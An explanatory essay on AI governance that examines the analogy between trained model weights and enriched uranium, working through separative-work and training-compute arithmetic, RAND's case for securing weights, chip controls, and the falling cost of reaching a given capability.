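# Trained Model Weights Compared with Enriched Uranium

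## What is being compared: enriched uranium, bomb designs and model weights

Some writers on artificial intelligence compare leaking or publicly releasing an AI model's weights to handing over enriched uranium rather than a bomb design. Weights are the numbers that determine what a trained model does. Producing them takes a long and expensive computation, and anyone who obtains the file gets the result without having to do the computation. Critics reply that weights are only information, that copies cost almost nothing, and that others can repeat the computation later for less money.

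The comparison between trained model weights and enriched uranium has no known originator. It is one of several analogies between AI and nuclear technology, and people who use them often disagree about which part of one corresponds to which part of the other.

### Bomb designs and fissile material

A nuclear weapon requires a design and fissile material, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. In practice, that material is plutonium or uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235. Producing the design and producing the material are very different kinds of work. In the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, scientists at Los Alamos designed the bombs, while huge industrial plants enriched uranium at Oak Ridge and produced plutonium at Hanford.

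Natural uranium is only about 0.7% uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The two isotopes are almost identical chemically, so a plant has to separate them by their small difference in mass. Modern plants pass uranium as a gas through centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders in which the heavier molecules drift towards the wall. Each machine changes the mixture very slightly, so plants link thousands of them together. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. Most power reactors run on uranium with 3–5% uranium-235, and weapons typically use around 90%.

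Designs also differ from material in that anyone can copy a drawing while its owner keeps the original. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) classes weapon designs among such easily copied goods. A kilogram of uranium can be in only one place, and its radioactivity helps inspectors find it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), relies heavily on accounting for who made the material, where it went and how its holders used it. Enrichment plants get special attention because their capacity determines a state's "breakout time", the shortest time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. Muth (2025) holds that the scarcity and careful custody of fissile material protect the world better than secrecy about weapon designs, and presents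 this as a minority position.

### Weights, training and the training recipe

Most current AI models are neural networks, very large formulas built from simple connected units called artificial neurons. *What are Weights?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), defines weights as the numerical parameters that set the strength of those connections. A large model has billions of weights.

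Training is the process that sets the numbers. They start out more or less random. For a language model, the training program feeds the network a stretch of text with the next word withheld, and the network outputs a probability for every word that might follow. The program then computes an error, which is small if the real next word received a high probability. A procedure called backpropagation works out, for each weight, how the error would change if that weight were slightly larger. Then every weight moves a little in the direction that lowers the error:

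new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error per unit change in the weight)

One such step achieves very little, so a training run repeats it over an enormous quantity of text. The total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) is the training compute. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives figures of about 2 × 10^21 FLOP for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, from 2023, a ten-thousandfold increase in four years.

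Once training ends, the weights stay fixed. Running the trained model to get an output is called inference. Each request uses a tiny amount of computation compared with the training run, but the total grows with the number of users. Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that most AI computing already went to inference.

A training run uses data and code to produce weights. The data are text, images and other examples, and the code defines the structure of the network and carries out the training steps. Neither can answer a question or write a program until the run has produced weights. A training recipe is everything someone would need to know to produce comparable weights by training again, including the data, the code, settings such as the size of the network, and the know-how that engineers gain from runs that went wrong. A group with the recipe still has to find the chips and pay for the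 run. Having the weights lets a group skip the run and use the model with suitable chips and an inference program, some of which are free, but the group may not know how to make the next model.

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. These models are called open-weight, whether or not the data and training code are also public. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, lists Meta, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the developers that have done this, though not always with their most advanced models. People who download the weights can also customise the model, which NTIA says usually takes far less knowledge and computing power than training one from scratch.

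### Which part of AI is the uranium?

Laid side by side, the two processes give the following pairings, if weights are to stand for enriched uranium.

| Nuclear side | AI side | What the two share | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium ore | Training data | Raw material for the process | A training run does not use data up |
| Enrichment plant and its centrifuges | Data centre and its chips | Costly equipment that does the processing | Chips also run the finished model; centrifuges have no part in using uranium |
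| Enriched uranium | Weights | Product of the costly process | Weights can multiply at almost no cost |
| Weapon design | Training recipe | Information, easy to pass on | A design explains how to use the material; a recipe explains how to make it |

The last pairing, of bomb designs with training recipes, is the weakest. A training recipe is more like the blueprints and operating manuals of an enrichment plant than the drawings of a bomb, since it is for producing the material. A closer counterpart to a bomb design would be the instructions, software tools and perhaps further training that turn a general-purpose model to a particular harmful use. The pairing does hold in that someone with either a bomb design or a training recipe still has a large industrial task to do.

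The comparison is also weaker because model weights can be copied. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which examines how chips could help to verify AI rules and treaties, notes that once someone has access to model weights, the physical constraints on fissile material do not apply. The largest models' files run to terabytes, which may make an unauthorised copy somewhat easier to detect, but this is a modest obstacle compared with the guarding of a stockpile of fissile material.

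Published accounts of the analogy mostly concern hardware. Sastry and colleagues devote an appendix to the "compute-uranium analogy" ("compute" means computing power) and give two versions of it. In the first, shown in a diagram, chips take the place of unenriched uranium. Mining turns ore into yellowcake, a uranium concentrate, and enrichment turns yellowcake into low- or high-enriched uranium. In parallel, factories turn raw materials into chips, and training with those chips produces a model below or above some level of capability. In a footnote, they concede that this is inexact, because chips do the processing and data is what they process. A chip is therefore more like a centrifuge, and a data centre more like an enrichment plant.

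Training corresponds to enrichment in both versions, so the trained model corresponds to enriched uranium. Yet the same appendix finds no obvious nuclear parallel to releasing weights, which would let recipients bypass the compute needed for training. It compares a release with the spread of design information and does not discuss the reading its own diagram suggests, that a release is like a transfer of enriched material.

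Others compare the chips themselves to enriched uranium. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) treats enriched uranium or plutonium as the finite physical input needed for bombs and advanced chips as the one needed for AI models, which makes the model the counterpart of the bomb. On a similar basis, Belfield proposes an agreement modelled on the NPT under which only countries that comply with international safeguards could import the most advanced chips. One argument for it is that the supply chain for chips is narrower than the nuclear one. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in chipmaking have one to three companies. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* accepts that compute is the closest analogue but argues that it is not close enough,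 because AI has no input that governments can withhold as they can withhold plutonium and enriched uranium.

A blunter version of the analogy compares model weights to a finished nuclear weapon, ready to use. Balakrishnan and McIntyre report in *AI can’t be slowed down, Hinton says* that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, likened open-sourcing big models to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, a chain of electronics shops. According to Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, the legal scholar made a similar comparison, saying that nobody proposed to protect the world from nuclear annihilation by giving every country the bomb. Comparing weights to enriched uranium is a more limited claim, because turning uranium into a bomb still requires a design, engineering and someone who wants to build one.

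Governments would guard different things depending on whether they compare uranium to chips or to model weights. If chips are the uranium, export controls and a hardware register are the natural measures. If weights are, the vulnerable points are the developer's computer security and the decision to publish, and even a perfect register of chips would not reveal that a weights file had been stolen.

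### How researchers use the nuclear comparison

Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are far more common than the specific comparison between model weights and enriched uranium. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) searched academic databases and the web and reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. Because the search targeted such works, the count indicates the size of this literature but not its share of all AI governance research. Nuclear comparisons seem even more common in journalism and government. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, a critical essay, Gibbons (2026) writes that the nuclear analogy appears to have prevailed over more than fifty analogies for AI.

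Hatz sorts the 43 works by the problem they address. Some cover the first years of the nuclear age, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the failed attempts at international control after the war. Others deal with rivalry between states or with international institutions, among which the IAEA is both the favourite model and the most criticised. A newer group deals with domestic safety rules and draws on the regulation of nuclear power stations.

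The review's main finding is that much of this work does not depend on AI and nuclear technology being alike. Some of it borrows vocabulary from nuclear strategy. One proposal adapts mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states deter one another from seeking dominance through superintelligent AI by threatening each other's AI infrastructure. Nuclear history also offers warnings, such as the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American scheme for international control that the Soviet Union rejected as a way of locking in American superiority. Because statesmen once seriously discussed such schemes, equally radical proposals for AI are easier to raise. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues against restricting access to models, defends borrowing from the IAEA on similar grounds and calls the analogy "functional and institutional, not literal".

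That defence does not apply to the comparison between weights and uranium. Anyone who makes that comparison is making a causal claim, that a costly process stands between a would-be user and a dangerous capability, and that handing over the product removes the obstacle. For the claim to hold, weights and uranium must be alike in this respect. The reviewed literature is of little help here because it usually compares fissile material to chips, not weights. Hatz mentions the release of weights chiefly as a limit of the analogy, a risk without a direct nuclear parallel.

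### The four disputed questions

The comparison assumes that fissile material is the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon, so that a state or group with a good design but no uranium cannot proceed, while one with uranium is most of the way there. If engineering skill and organisation are often the harder part, the nuclear half of the comparison is weak, regardless of what is true of AI.

Making weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium requires separating the isotopes, whereas a better algorithm can let developers reach the same AI capability with less training compute. Developers can also use distillation, training one model on the outputs of another to pass on some of its abilities. If these methods work well enough, lacking the weights is a smaller disadvantage than the comparison with uranium implies.

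Training runs become cheaper to repeat as hardware and methods improve. Sastry and colleagues expect a capability that only a few rich developers have at first to spread to others with less and less compute. Cheaper centrifuges can also lower the price of enrichment, but the separative work needed to produce a given quantity of weapons-grade uranium does not shrink. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, describes open-weight models as catching up with closed ones in only a few months. That shows how quickly well-funded developers follow one another, but not when a small group could repeat a run. If people could have trained a model themselves two years after its release, the effect of the release is to give them the model two years earlier, and people disagree about how much harm or preparation could happen in that time.

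A stock of enriched uranium is enough for a limited number of weapons, and inspectors can count it, seal it or take it away. By contrast, a file of model weights can be copied for any number of holders, and no authority can be sure it has found every copy. Each holder still needs chips to run the model, and more chips to run it at scale.

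## The case that weights are stored work

The causal claim behind the comparison breaks down into four premises and a conclusion:

1. Training is the costly step in producing a capable model.
2. Nobody knows how to get weights of that quality without doing the training, except by copying them from someone who has done it.
3. Anyone who holds the weights can use the model and skip the training.
4. Anyone who holds only the ideas, meaning the training recipe, still has the training to do.
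5. Therefore a leak of weights transfers more than a leak of ideas.

The same argument applies to uranium, with enrichment in place of training and the plans for an enrichment plant in place of the recipe. "More" in the conclusion means that the recipient has less left to do before using the product. That would be true even if training were cheap, but it matters because training is expensive. The claim that there is no other way to get the weights is the easiest to dispute, because it depends on what engineers have managed so far, and better algorithms or distillation may weaken it.

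### Why RAND singles out the weights

Sella Nevo and five co-authors made most of this argument in a 2024 report for RAND, an American research organisation, on how developers can protect weights from theft. They gave two reasons for concentrating on weights rather than the many other things worth stealing from an AI company.

The first is how much goes into the weights, which are the "culmination" of several demanding prerequisites, including computing power, training data and improvements to algorithms. For GPT-4 the report cites thousands of GPU-years (a GPU is the kind of chip that does most AI training). Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Thieves who fail to copy the weights would have to meet all the same prerequisites to reproduce them. If they succeed, they need only the model's architecture and the computing power to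 run it. They may be able to infer the architecture, which is the structure of the network before training, from the weights. The report puts the computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes, and a thousand of them make about 750 English words.

At half a cent per thousand tokens, $78 million pays for roughly 16 trillion tokens, or 12 trillion words. A thief would have to generate about that much text with GPT-4 before the cost of running it equaled the cost of training it.

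RAND's other, practical reason is that weights are easier to guard than architectures or training data. An architecture is little enough information for an engineer to memorize, and many of the staff need to know it. Training data often come from public websites or commercial sellers, so the developer never had sole control of them. Few people need to read the whole weights file, and a company can let everyone else use the model through an interface that doesn't allow copying. If RAND is right, a determined rival will probably get many of the ideas anyway, and the training run is the obstacle that remains.

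In an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo said that someone who obtains the weights avoids "at least hundreds of millions of dollars" of expense, and probably far more once talent and infrastructure are included. They still need some understanding of machine learning and may lack some details of the architecture, but Nevo called these "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights.

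When Rodriguez asked whether stolen weights lose their value once newer models overtake them, Nevo said it depends on what the thief wants. In economic competition between countries, a model's age matters, although a theft might still bring years of advantage. If a model can help someone do something terrible, it makes no difference that its developer has a better one a few months later. Similarly, highly enriched uranium from the 1960s is still usable in weapons.

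RAND had been a little more cautious the year before. It wrote in its 2023 interim report that a thief could use the full model at a tiny fraction of its training cost "in some (though not all) cases" (quoted in Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024, *AI Emergency Preparedness*). The qualification matters because thieves still need chips.

Sastry and colleagues note that published weights spare the recipient the training run. They also observe that information about the design of nuclear weapons has often not been enough for a country to acquire them. This second point concerns weapon designs rather than training recipes, so it only indirectly supports the view that weights are stored work.

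### The work in a kilogram of enriched uranium

For uranium, the amount of work that a recipient avoids is a matter of textbook arithmetic. Energy Education's *Separative work unit* sets out the two parts of the calculation. The first is a mass balance. An enrichment plant takes in feed and turns out two streams: the product, which is richer in uranium-235, and the tails, which are poorer. No uranium disappears, so the masses on each side must match, both for uranium as a whole and for uranium-235 alone. If F and P are the masses of feed and product, and x is the share of uranium-235 in each stream, then

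F / P = (x_product − x_tails) / (x_feed − x_tails)

Suppose natural uranium, which is 0.711% uranium-235, is enriched to 90%, leaving tails at 0.3%. The ratio of feed to product is then 0.897 / 0.00411, or about 218. One kilogram of product therefore takes about 218 kilograms of natural uranium and leaves about 217 kilograms of tails.

The second part is a "value function", which assigns a number to uranium of any concentration:

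V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The function is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture becomes purer in either direction. Separative work is the total value of what leaves the plant minus the value of what went in, with each stream weighted by its mass. V is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, so for one kilogram of product the work is

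(1 × 1.758) + (217.25 × 5.771) − (218.25 × 4.869) ≈ 193 separative work units (SWU)

The separative work unit (SWU) is in effect a kilogram, and the cost of an enrichment task is directly proportional to the number of units, according to an explanatory note from MIT. Someone who receives a kilogram of 90% uranium therefore avoids paying for 193 SWU and doesn't need to own a plant. Receiving the plans of a centrifuge would save them none of that work.

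The work of enriching uranium from 0.711% to 90% is spread very unevenly across the stages. The table shows the material needed at each stage to make one kilogram of final product, assuming the tails always contain 0.3%.

| Uranium-235 content | Material remaining | Work done so far | Share of total work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 218 kg | 0 SWU | 0% |
| 4% (typical reactor fuel) | 24 kg | 128 SWU | 66% |
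| 20% | 4.6 kg | 174 SWU | 90% |
| 90% | 1 kg | 193 SWU | 100% |

Two-thirds of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is done by the time it is fit for a power station, because the plant has the most material to process at the start. It begins with 218 kilograms, nearly all of it uranium-238, but has only 24 kilograms left when the uranium-235 content reaches 4%, and less than five at 20%. A stock of reactor fuel is therefore much closer to weapons grade than the percentages suggest.

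### The work in a weights file

The nearest equivalent for a language model is a rule of thumb for training compute:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per weight for each token. To make its prediction, the network multiplies a number by the weight and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. Backpropagation takes about four more, two to pass the error back through the network and two to calculate how the weight should change.

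Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Running the finished model needs only the two operations per parameter used for prediction, so each token takes about 2N, or 8.1 × 10^11 FLOP. Dividing the training total by this figure gives roughly 47 trillion tokens. Someone who received the file and ran a billion tokens through it every day would need about 128 years to use as many operations as Meta used in training. This ratio doesn't depend on the model's size, because 6ND divided by 2N is 3D. By this rule, training any model takes as many operations as running it on three times the number of tokens it was trained on.

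*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives the figures needed to repeat the calculation for a newer open-weight model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, but its mixture-of-experts design uses only about 49 billion of them for each token, so N is about 49 billion. With 33 trillion training tokens, the estimate is 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about the computation needed to run the model for 99 trillion tokens. The estimate covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and omits the extra operations that long texts require.

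By this estimate, training V4-Pro took about a quarter as many operations as training Llama 3.1 405B, yet DeepSeek reported that V4-Pro's strongest mode set a new standard for open models in 2026. Training compute measures the effort that went into a model, but it is a useful measure of capability only when comparing models trained by similar methods.

These sums also leave out everything before the final run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated what share of three companies' R&D compute spending went to the runs that produced their released models. For OpenAI, the share was 9.6% of about $5 billion in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, it was 12.3% of $216 million and 22.6% of $141 million over twelve-month periods in 2024 and 2025. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data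 generation and models that were never released. The estimates are rough, but final runs were clearly the smaller part of spending at all three companies.

This complicates the premise that training is the costly step. R is the cost of exploration, T the cost of the final run and U the cost of using the model. A developer starting from nothing pays R + T + U, one with the recipe pays T + U, and one with the weights pays only U. The weights therefore always save T more than the recipe does. But if all of OpenAI's exploration in 2024 had been necessary for the models it released, which is surely an overstatement, a rival with the complete recipe would have saved about nine-tenths of R + T without the weights. That rival could also use what it had learned to build the next model, for which weights alone are much less help.

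A group that cannot afford T gets a working model from the weights but nothing it can run from the recipe. The argument from stored work is strongest for such groups and weakest for large companies and states that already have data centres.

### Low enrichment and pretraining

Like uranium enrichment, model training happens in stages. Post-training follows pretraining and usually has two parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

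Pretraining can be compared to low enrichment. Uranium at 4% has ordinary uses of its own and is also the starting material for more highly enriched uranium, with most of the work already done. A pretrained model is similar, though a few years ago pretraining accounted for an even larger share of the work. A diagram in the Institute for Law & AI's *Simplified AI Compute Lifecycle* assigns about 99% of development compute to pretraining and 1% to everything after it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives actual figures of 2,664,000 GPU-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model could handle, and 5,000 for post-training, which is about 0.2% of the total. By this measure, DeepSeek-V3 was nearer to completion after pretraining than 20% enriched uranium is to weapons grade. The post-training figure somewhat understates the work, however, because DeepSeek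 used that stage to distil reasoning ability from its R1 models, which had needed training of their own.

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, dates the era of pretraining to 2018–2023. Between GPT-1 and GPT-4, OpenAI increased the amount of pretraining by a factor of a million. The leading developers then turned to large amounts of RL on models they had already pretrained. According to Epoch AI, a research group, OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 and still got better results on many useful tasks, such as coding and search, by putting more into post-training. Epoch AI adds that post-training is hard to scale quickly because it takes a lot of experimentation and good data, which developers have to design and collect.

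Cursor, a company that makes AI tools for programmers, built its model Composer 2.5 from the open weights of Kimi K2.5, a model by the Chinese developer Moonshot. Cursor attributes 85% of Composer 2.5's compute to additional training and RL, which leaves 15% inherited with the Kimi weights. Uranium that had received 15% of the work needed to make it weapons-grade would still be below 1% uranium-235, close to the natural level. Even so, Cursor evidently thought the head start was worth having. The 85% includes additional training other than RL and describes one specialised product, so it should not be taken as typical of the industry.

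There is also little reason to expect a usual split between training stages. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes a test in which researchers fixed a total budget, stopped pretraining at different points and used the remainder for RL. At low budgets, the best results came from using nearly everything for pretraining, because extra RL did not make up for a weaker starting model. As the budget grew, the best share for RL in a model with 20 million weights rose from 5% to 32%. That model is some twenty thousand times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B, so the direction of the change is more informative than the percentages. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model of all three stages, in which the best split depends on the quality of the supervision as well as the budget, and the share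 for RL does not consistently rise or fall as the budget grows. With uranium, the formula determines how much work each stage needs once the concentrations are chosen.

As RL takes up more of training, it matters more which file leaks. A finished model's weights contain the results of every stage, including RL, so this shift does not reduce what a recipient gains from them. In 2024, a leak of only the pretrained model would have given the recipient nearly all of DeepSeek-V3's training, but a leak of the starting point for something like Composer 2.5 would leave most of the computation still to do.

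The growth of RL also makes 6ND a less complete estimate. During RL the model must generate attempts, at about 2N operations per token, before it can be trained on them, at about 6N. Generating text also uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does, which Denain and Wu allow for in their estimates. RL therefore accounts for a larger share of the training cost than of the operations.

### What "stored" means

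A battery gives back most of the electricity that charged it, but the electricity used to make enriched uranium or a weights file cannot be recovered from either one. The electricity that drove the centrifuges has turned into heat. Fission releases an enormous amount of energy, but that energy was in the uranium-235 nuclei before anyone mined them. A weights file does not return the operations used in training, and every answer from the model takes new operations and more electricity.

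Enriched uranium and trained weights both preserve the result of earlier work. Enrichment leaves atoms sorted as they almost never are in nature, and training leaves a set of numbers that nobody could have guessed. A printed table of logarithms is a simpler example. Someone did the long calculations once, and readers look up the answers instead of repeating them, though they still have to do a little arithmetic. The term "stored compute" makes sense if it means computation that the holder of the weights does not have to repeat.

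Training changes the values of the weights but not the size of the file, though the phrase can also suggest that the file fills up. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, the Cursor researcher Federico Cassano compares a model to a storage drive that can hold a certain number of bits. His comparison describes capacity, which is fixed before training begins. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes whether its weights are random or trained.

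SWU and FLOP also measure different things. Separative work depends on the amounts and concentrations of feed, product and tails, not on the machines or how well the operators ran them. Given feed and tails concentrations, an inspector can calculate the work represented by a kilogram of uranium enriched to 90%. FLOP counts the operations that the developer's chips performed. Two training runs can produce equally capable models with very different FLOP totals, and someone with a weights file can count the weights but cannot tell from them how many tokens the developer used in training.

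Stored separative work can be partly reused to make uranium at a lower enrichment. Diluting one kilogram of 90% uranium with about 26 kilograms of natural uranium gives 27 kilograms at 4%, which would otherwise have taken 143 SWU to make. The original kilogram took 193 SWU, so about a quarter of the work is lost in the mixing. Weights are less flexible. Starting from Kimi K2.5 saved Cursor a pretraining run, but only for a model with Kimi's structure.

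The work in separate batches of uranium adds up, too. Two kilograms at 90% represent 386 SWU and can be used for twice as much as one. But two models that each took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train do not combine into the equivalent of a model trained with 7.6 × 10^25, since much of what they learned is the same and their weights are not compatible. Two copies of one model contain no more training than a single copy, although they can serve more users. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, but could not simply pool them. It had to train another model, which generated text and learned to match the probabilities that the specialists assigned to that text.

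## Two rival views of what matters

Many writers on AI policy disagree with guarding model weights as closely as states guard fissile material, though doing so seems natural if weights store the work of training. Some hold that weights are files, which nobody can be sure of keeping in one place, so controls have to fall on chips. Others hold that secrecy only delays the day when someone else trains an equal model, so the lasting advantage is knowing how to train one and having the means to do it.

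### Chips as the material to control

Sastry and colleagues make the fullest case for controlling chips. Large-scale AI work takes thousands of specialised chips in big data centres, which are hard to hide. Sellers can withhold chips, regulators can measure how much computing power someone has, and the supply chain has few suppliers. Data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to restrict because they are easy to copy.

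This is also a reason to act early. A government can limit who builds the most advanced models by limiting who gets the chips. Once such models exist, Klyman and Piliero consider it next to impossible to stop them from spreading (*AI and the A-bomb*, 2024). Intelligence agencies can usually notice reactors, centrifuges or scientists crossing a border, but a download is much harder to notice. The developer's safety training offers little protection because users can cheaply remove it by fine-tuning the model. US policy still concentrates on hardware. In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and began requiring licences for five more countries (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

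In 2025, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed controlling both chips and weights. Governments would treat advanced chips much like enriched uranium, tracking their location to restrict their spread. Developers would protect weights as sensitive information and tightly restrict access to any model that could do great harm. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner lists a third part of the plan, technical safeguards that make a model less likely to help an attacker. She notes that all three parts are meant to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and other malicious actors. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang address rivalry between great powers separately, through the threat of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

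In this plan, chips play the role of uranium, and weights are closer to a state secret such as a bomb design. But the two kinds of control depend on each other, because chip controls limit who can train a model, and a leak lets people have one without training it. If weights were as little use on their own as a bomb design, a leak would hardly matter while the chips stayed under control. Securing the weights therefore makes sense only if, like enriched uranium, they spare the holder a hard step.

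### Whether AI has anything like uranium to withhold

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, writing in AI Frontiers, doubt that even chips are comparable to uranium. They describe nuclear non-proliferation as essentially an export cartel that lets some countries have nuclear material for energy and keeps it from those that want weapons. A cartel works only if its members control something that others can't get elsewhere.

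Chips come close to meeting that condition now. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most advanced chips and relies on machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML, while Nvidia dominates chip design. Horowitz and Kahn expect this to be temporary. They point to reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China, where companies also have strong economic reasons to learn to make their own. Better algorithms reduce the need for the best hardware. And if open models from developers close behind the leaders are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, states have less reason to stockpile controlled chips.

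They write only briefly about trained models, arguing that their spread is even harder to prevent because models are software and companies have a profit incentive to make them widely available. The point about profit is weaker, because a company can sell the use of a model to millions of people without giving any of them the weights, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

Horowitz and Kahn are looking for an input that governments can withhold, because uranium is an input to a bomb. But enriched uranium is also the output of a plant, and weights are likewise both the output of a training run and an input for anyone who wants to use the model. While the file stays on the developer's servers, the developer can refuse it to others, just as a state can refuse to sell uranium. However, a state that loses ten kilograms of uranium can still withhold the rest of its stock, while a single leaked copy of the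 weights may be enough to supply everyone who wants them.

Their other objection is about what the holder gains. The strategic value of having a nuclear weapon is binary, because even the oldest and crudest one transforms a state's position in the world. They argue that AI is more like aircraft carriers or electricity, because its value depends on how well it performs. This counts against the comparison with uranium, because it lowers the value of a leak. A state with no fissile material that receives enough for a bomb overcomes an obstacle it could not have removed any other way. Someone who receives leaked weights could already download the best open model, so they gain only the difference in performance between the two.

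In competition between states, a model's value seems to rise gradually with its capability, at least for now. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might one day give its creator a lasting advantage, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. For a single attacker with one task, a model's usefulness may rise much more steeply. Pilz, Heim and Brown observe in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that models sometimes get much better at a task after a small increase in training compute, although they add that most of these jumps are rapid slopes rather than single steps. If a leaked model can guide a novice through an attack and the best open model cannot, the leak matters a great deal for that attack, even if the two models are similar in general.

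### Released weights and leaked designs

Sastry and colleagues see a different gap in the nuclear analogy, which has no obvious parallel to releasing weights. A weapon design has often not been enough for a country to build a bomb, so they conclude that a bad actor who obtained the scientific information would not seriously undermine the non-proliferation regime. Public weights, however, would seriously threaten controls on chips, because one person with moderate skill in machine learning would no longer need to train the model. They therefore call for strong cybersecurity at AI companies and for governments to act before capable weights are widely available, instead of waiting for crises as they did with nuclear technology.

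The argument shows that released weights are unlike leaked designs, but anyone who compares weights to enriched uranium already believes that, so it does not refute the comparison. Weights differ from designs because they let the recipient skip the expensive process, as enriched uranium does. Sastry and colleagues have identified two properties that weights combine but that belong to separate things in the nuclear case.

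| | Can the recipient copy it? | Does it spare the recipient the costly process? |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon design | Yes | No |
| Enriched uranium | No | Yes |
| Model weights | Yes | Yes |

A leak of weights is in one respect worse than a loss of uranium, because weights can be copied. Far more people could end up with the weights than could share a stolen stock of uranium, and the developer may not notice the theft, because the thief leaves the original in place.

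The harm each could do is harder to compare. A group that wants to kill people knows roughly what to do with weapons-grade uranium. The danger of a weights file depends on the model, the chips available to run it and what else the attacker has. Sastry and colleagues similarly point out in a footnote that an observer can infer a fairly narrow set of uses for enriched uranium, while a capable model has many more. Most models that have leaked or been publicly released have caused nothing comparable to a nuclear explosion, so a leak is worse than lost uranium only if the model's abilities are dangerous enough.

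### How the same capability becomes cheaper

Whatever the effect of a leak, it may not last, because other people can train models too. Pilz and colleagues explain why this gets easier with a simple model built from two functions. Hardware turns money into operations, so an investment of *i* dollars buys *b* = *f*_h(*i*) operations. Algorithms turn operations into performance, so a training run of *b* operations produces a model with performance *p* = *f*_a(*b*). Combining them gives the performance that a given investment can buy, which they call compute investment efficiency:

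p = f_c(i) = f_a(f_h(i))

Better chips raise the first function and better methods raise the second, so the same money buys a better model each year. The same performance also costs less, so more people can afford to train a model that reaches it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They also describe a performance effect, in which every budget, including the largest, buys higher performance than before.

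To show how the two effects combine, they imagine a "Capability X" that a model gains when its performance passes some threshold. At first nobody can reach the threshold. After one round of improvements, a large investor at the frontier trains a model with the capability. After a second round, a company with a moderate budget can do the same, and after a third, so can an individual. By then the large investor is well past the threshold and may have discovered capabilities that nobody else can reproduce.

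Some invented numbers give an idea of the delays. Suppose that training a model with Capability X costs $100 million today, and that the cost falls by the same factor every year. A developer with a budget of B dollars then has to wait

log(100,000,000 / B) ÷ log(yearly factor)

years before training one.

| Budget | Wait if the cost halves each year | Wait if the cost falls to a tenth each year |
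|---|---|---|
| $25 million | 2 years | 7 months |
| $1 million | 6.6 years | 2 years |
| $10,000 | 13.3 years | 4 years |

If the weights leak today, everyone in the table can get the model immediately, although they still need chips to run it. The leak only brings forward access they would have gained anyway, by at most two years for the company with $25 million and up to thirteen for the individual with $10,000, so people with little money gain far more time. Meanwhile, if costs halve each year at every level of performance, a large investor that keeps spending $100 million will, after two years, be training models that would have cost $400 million at the start.

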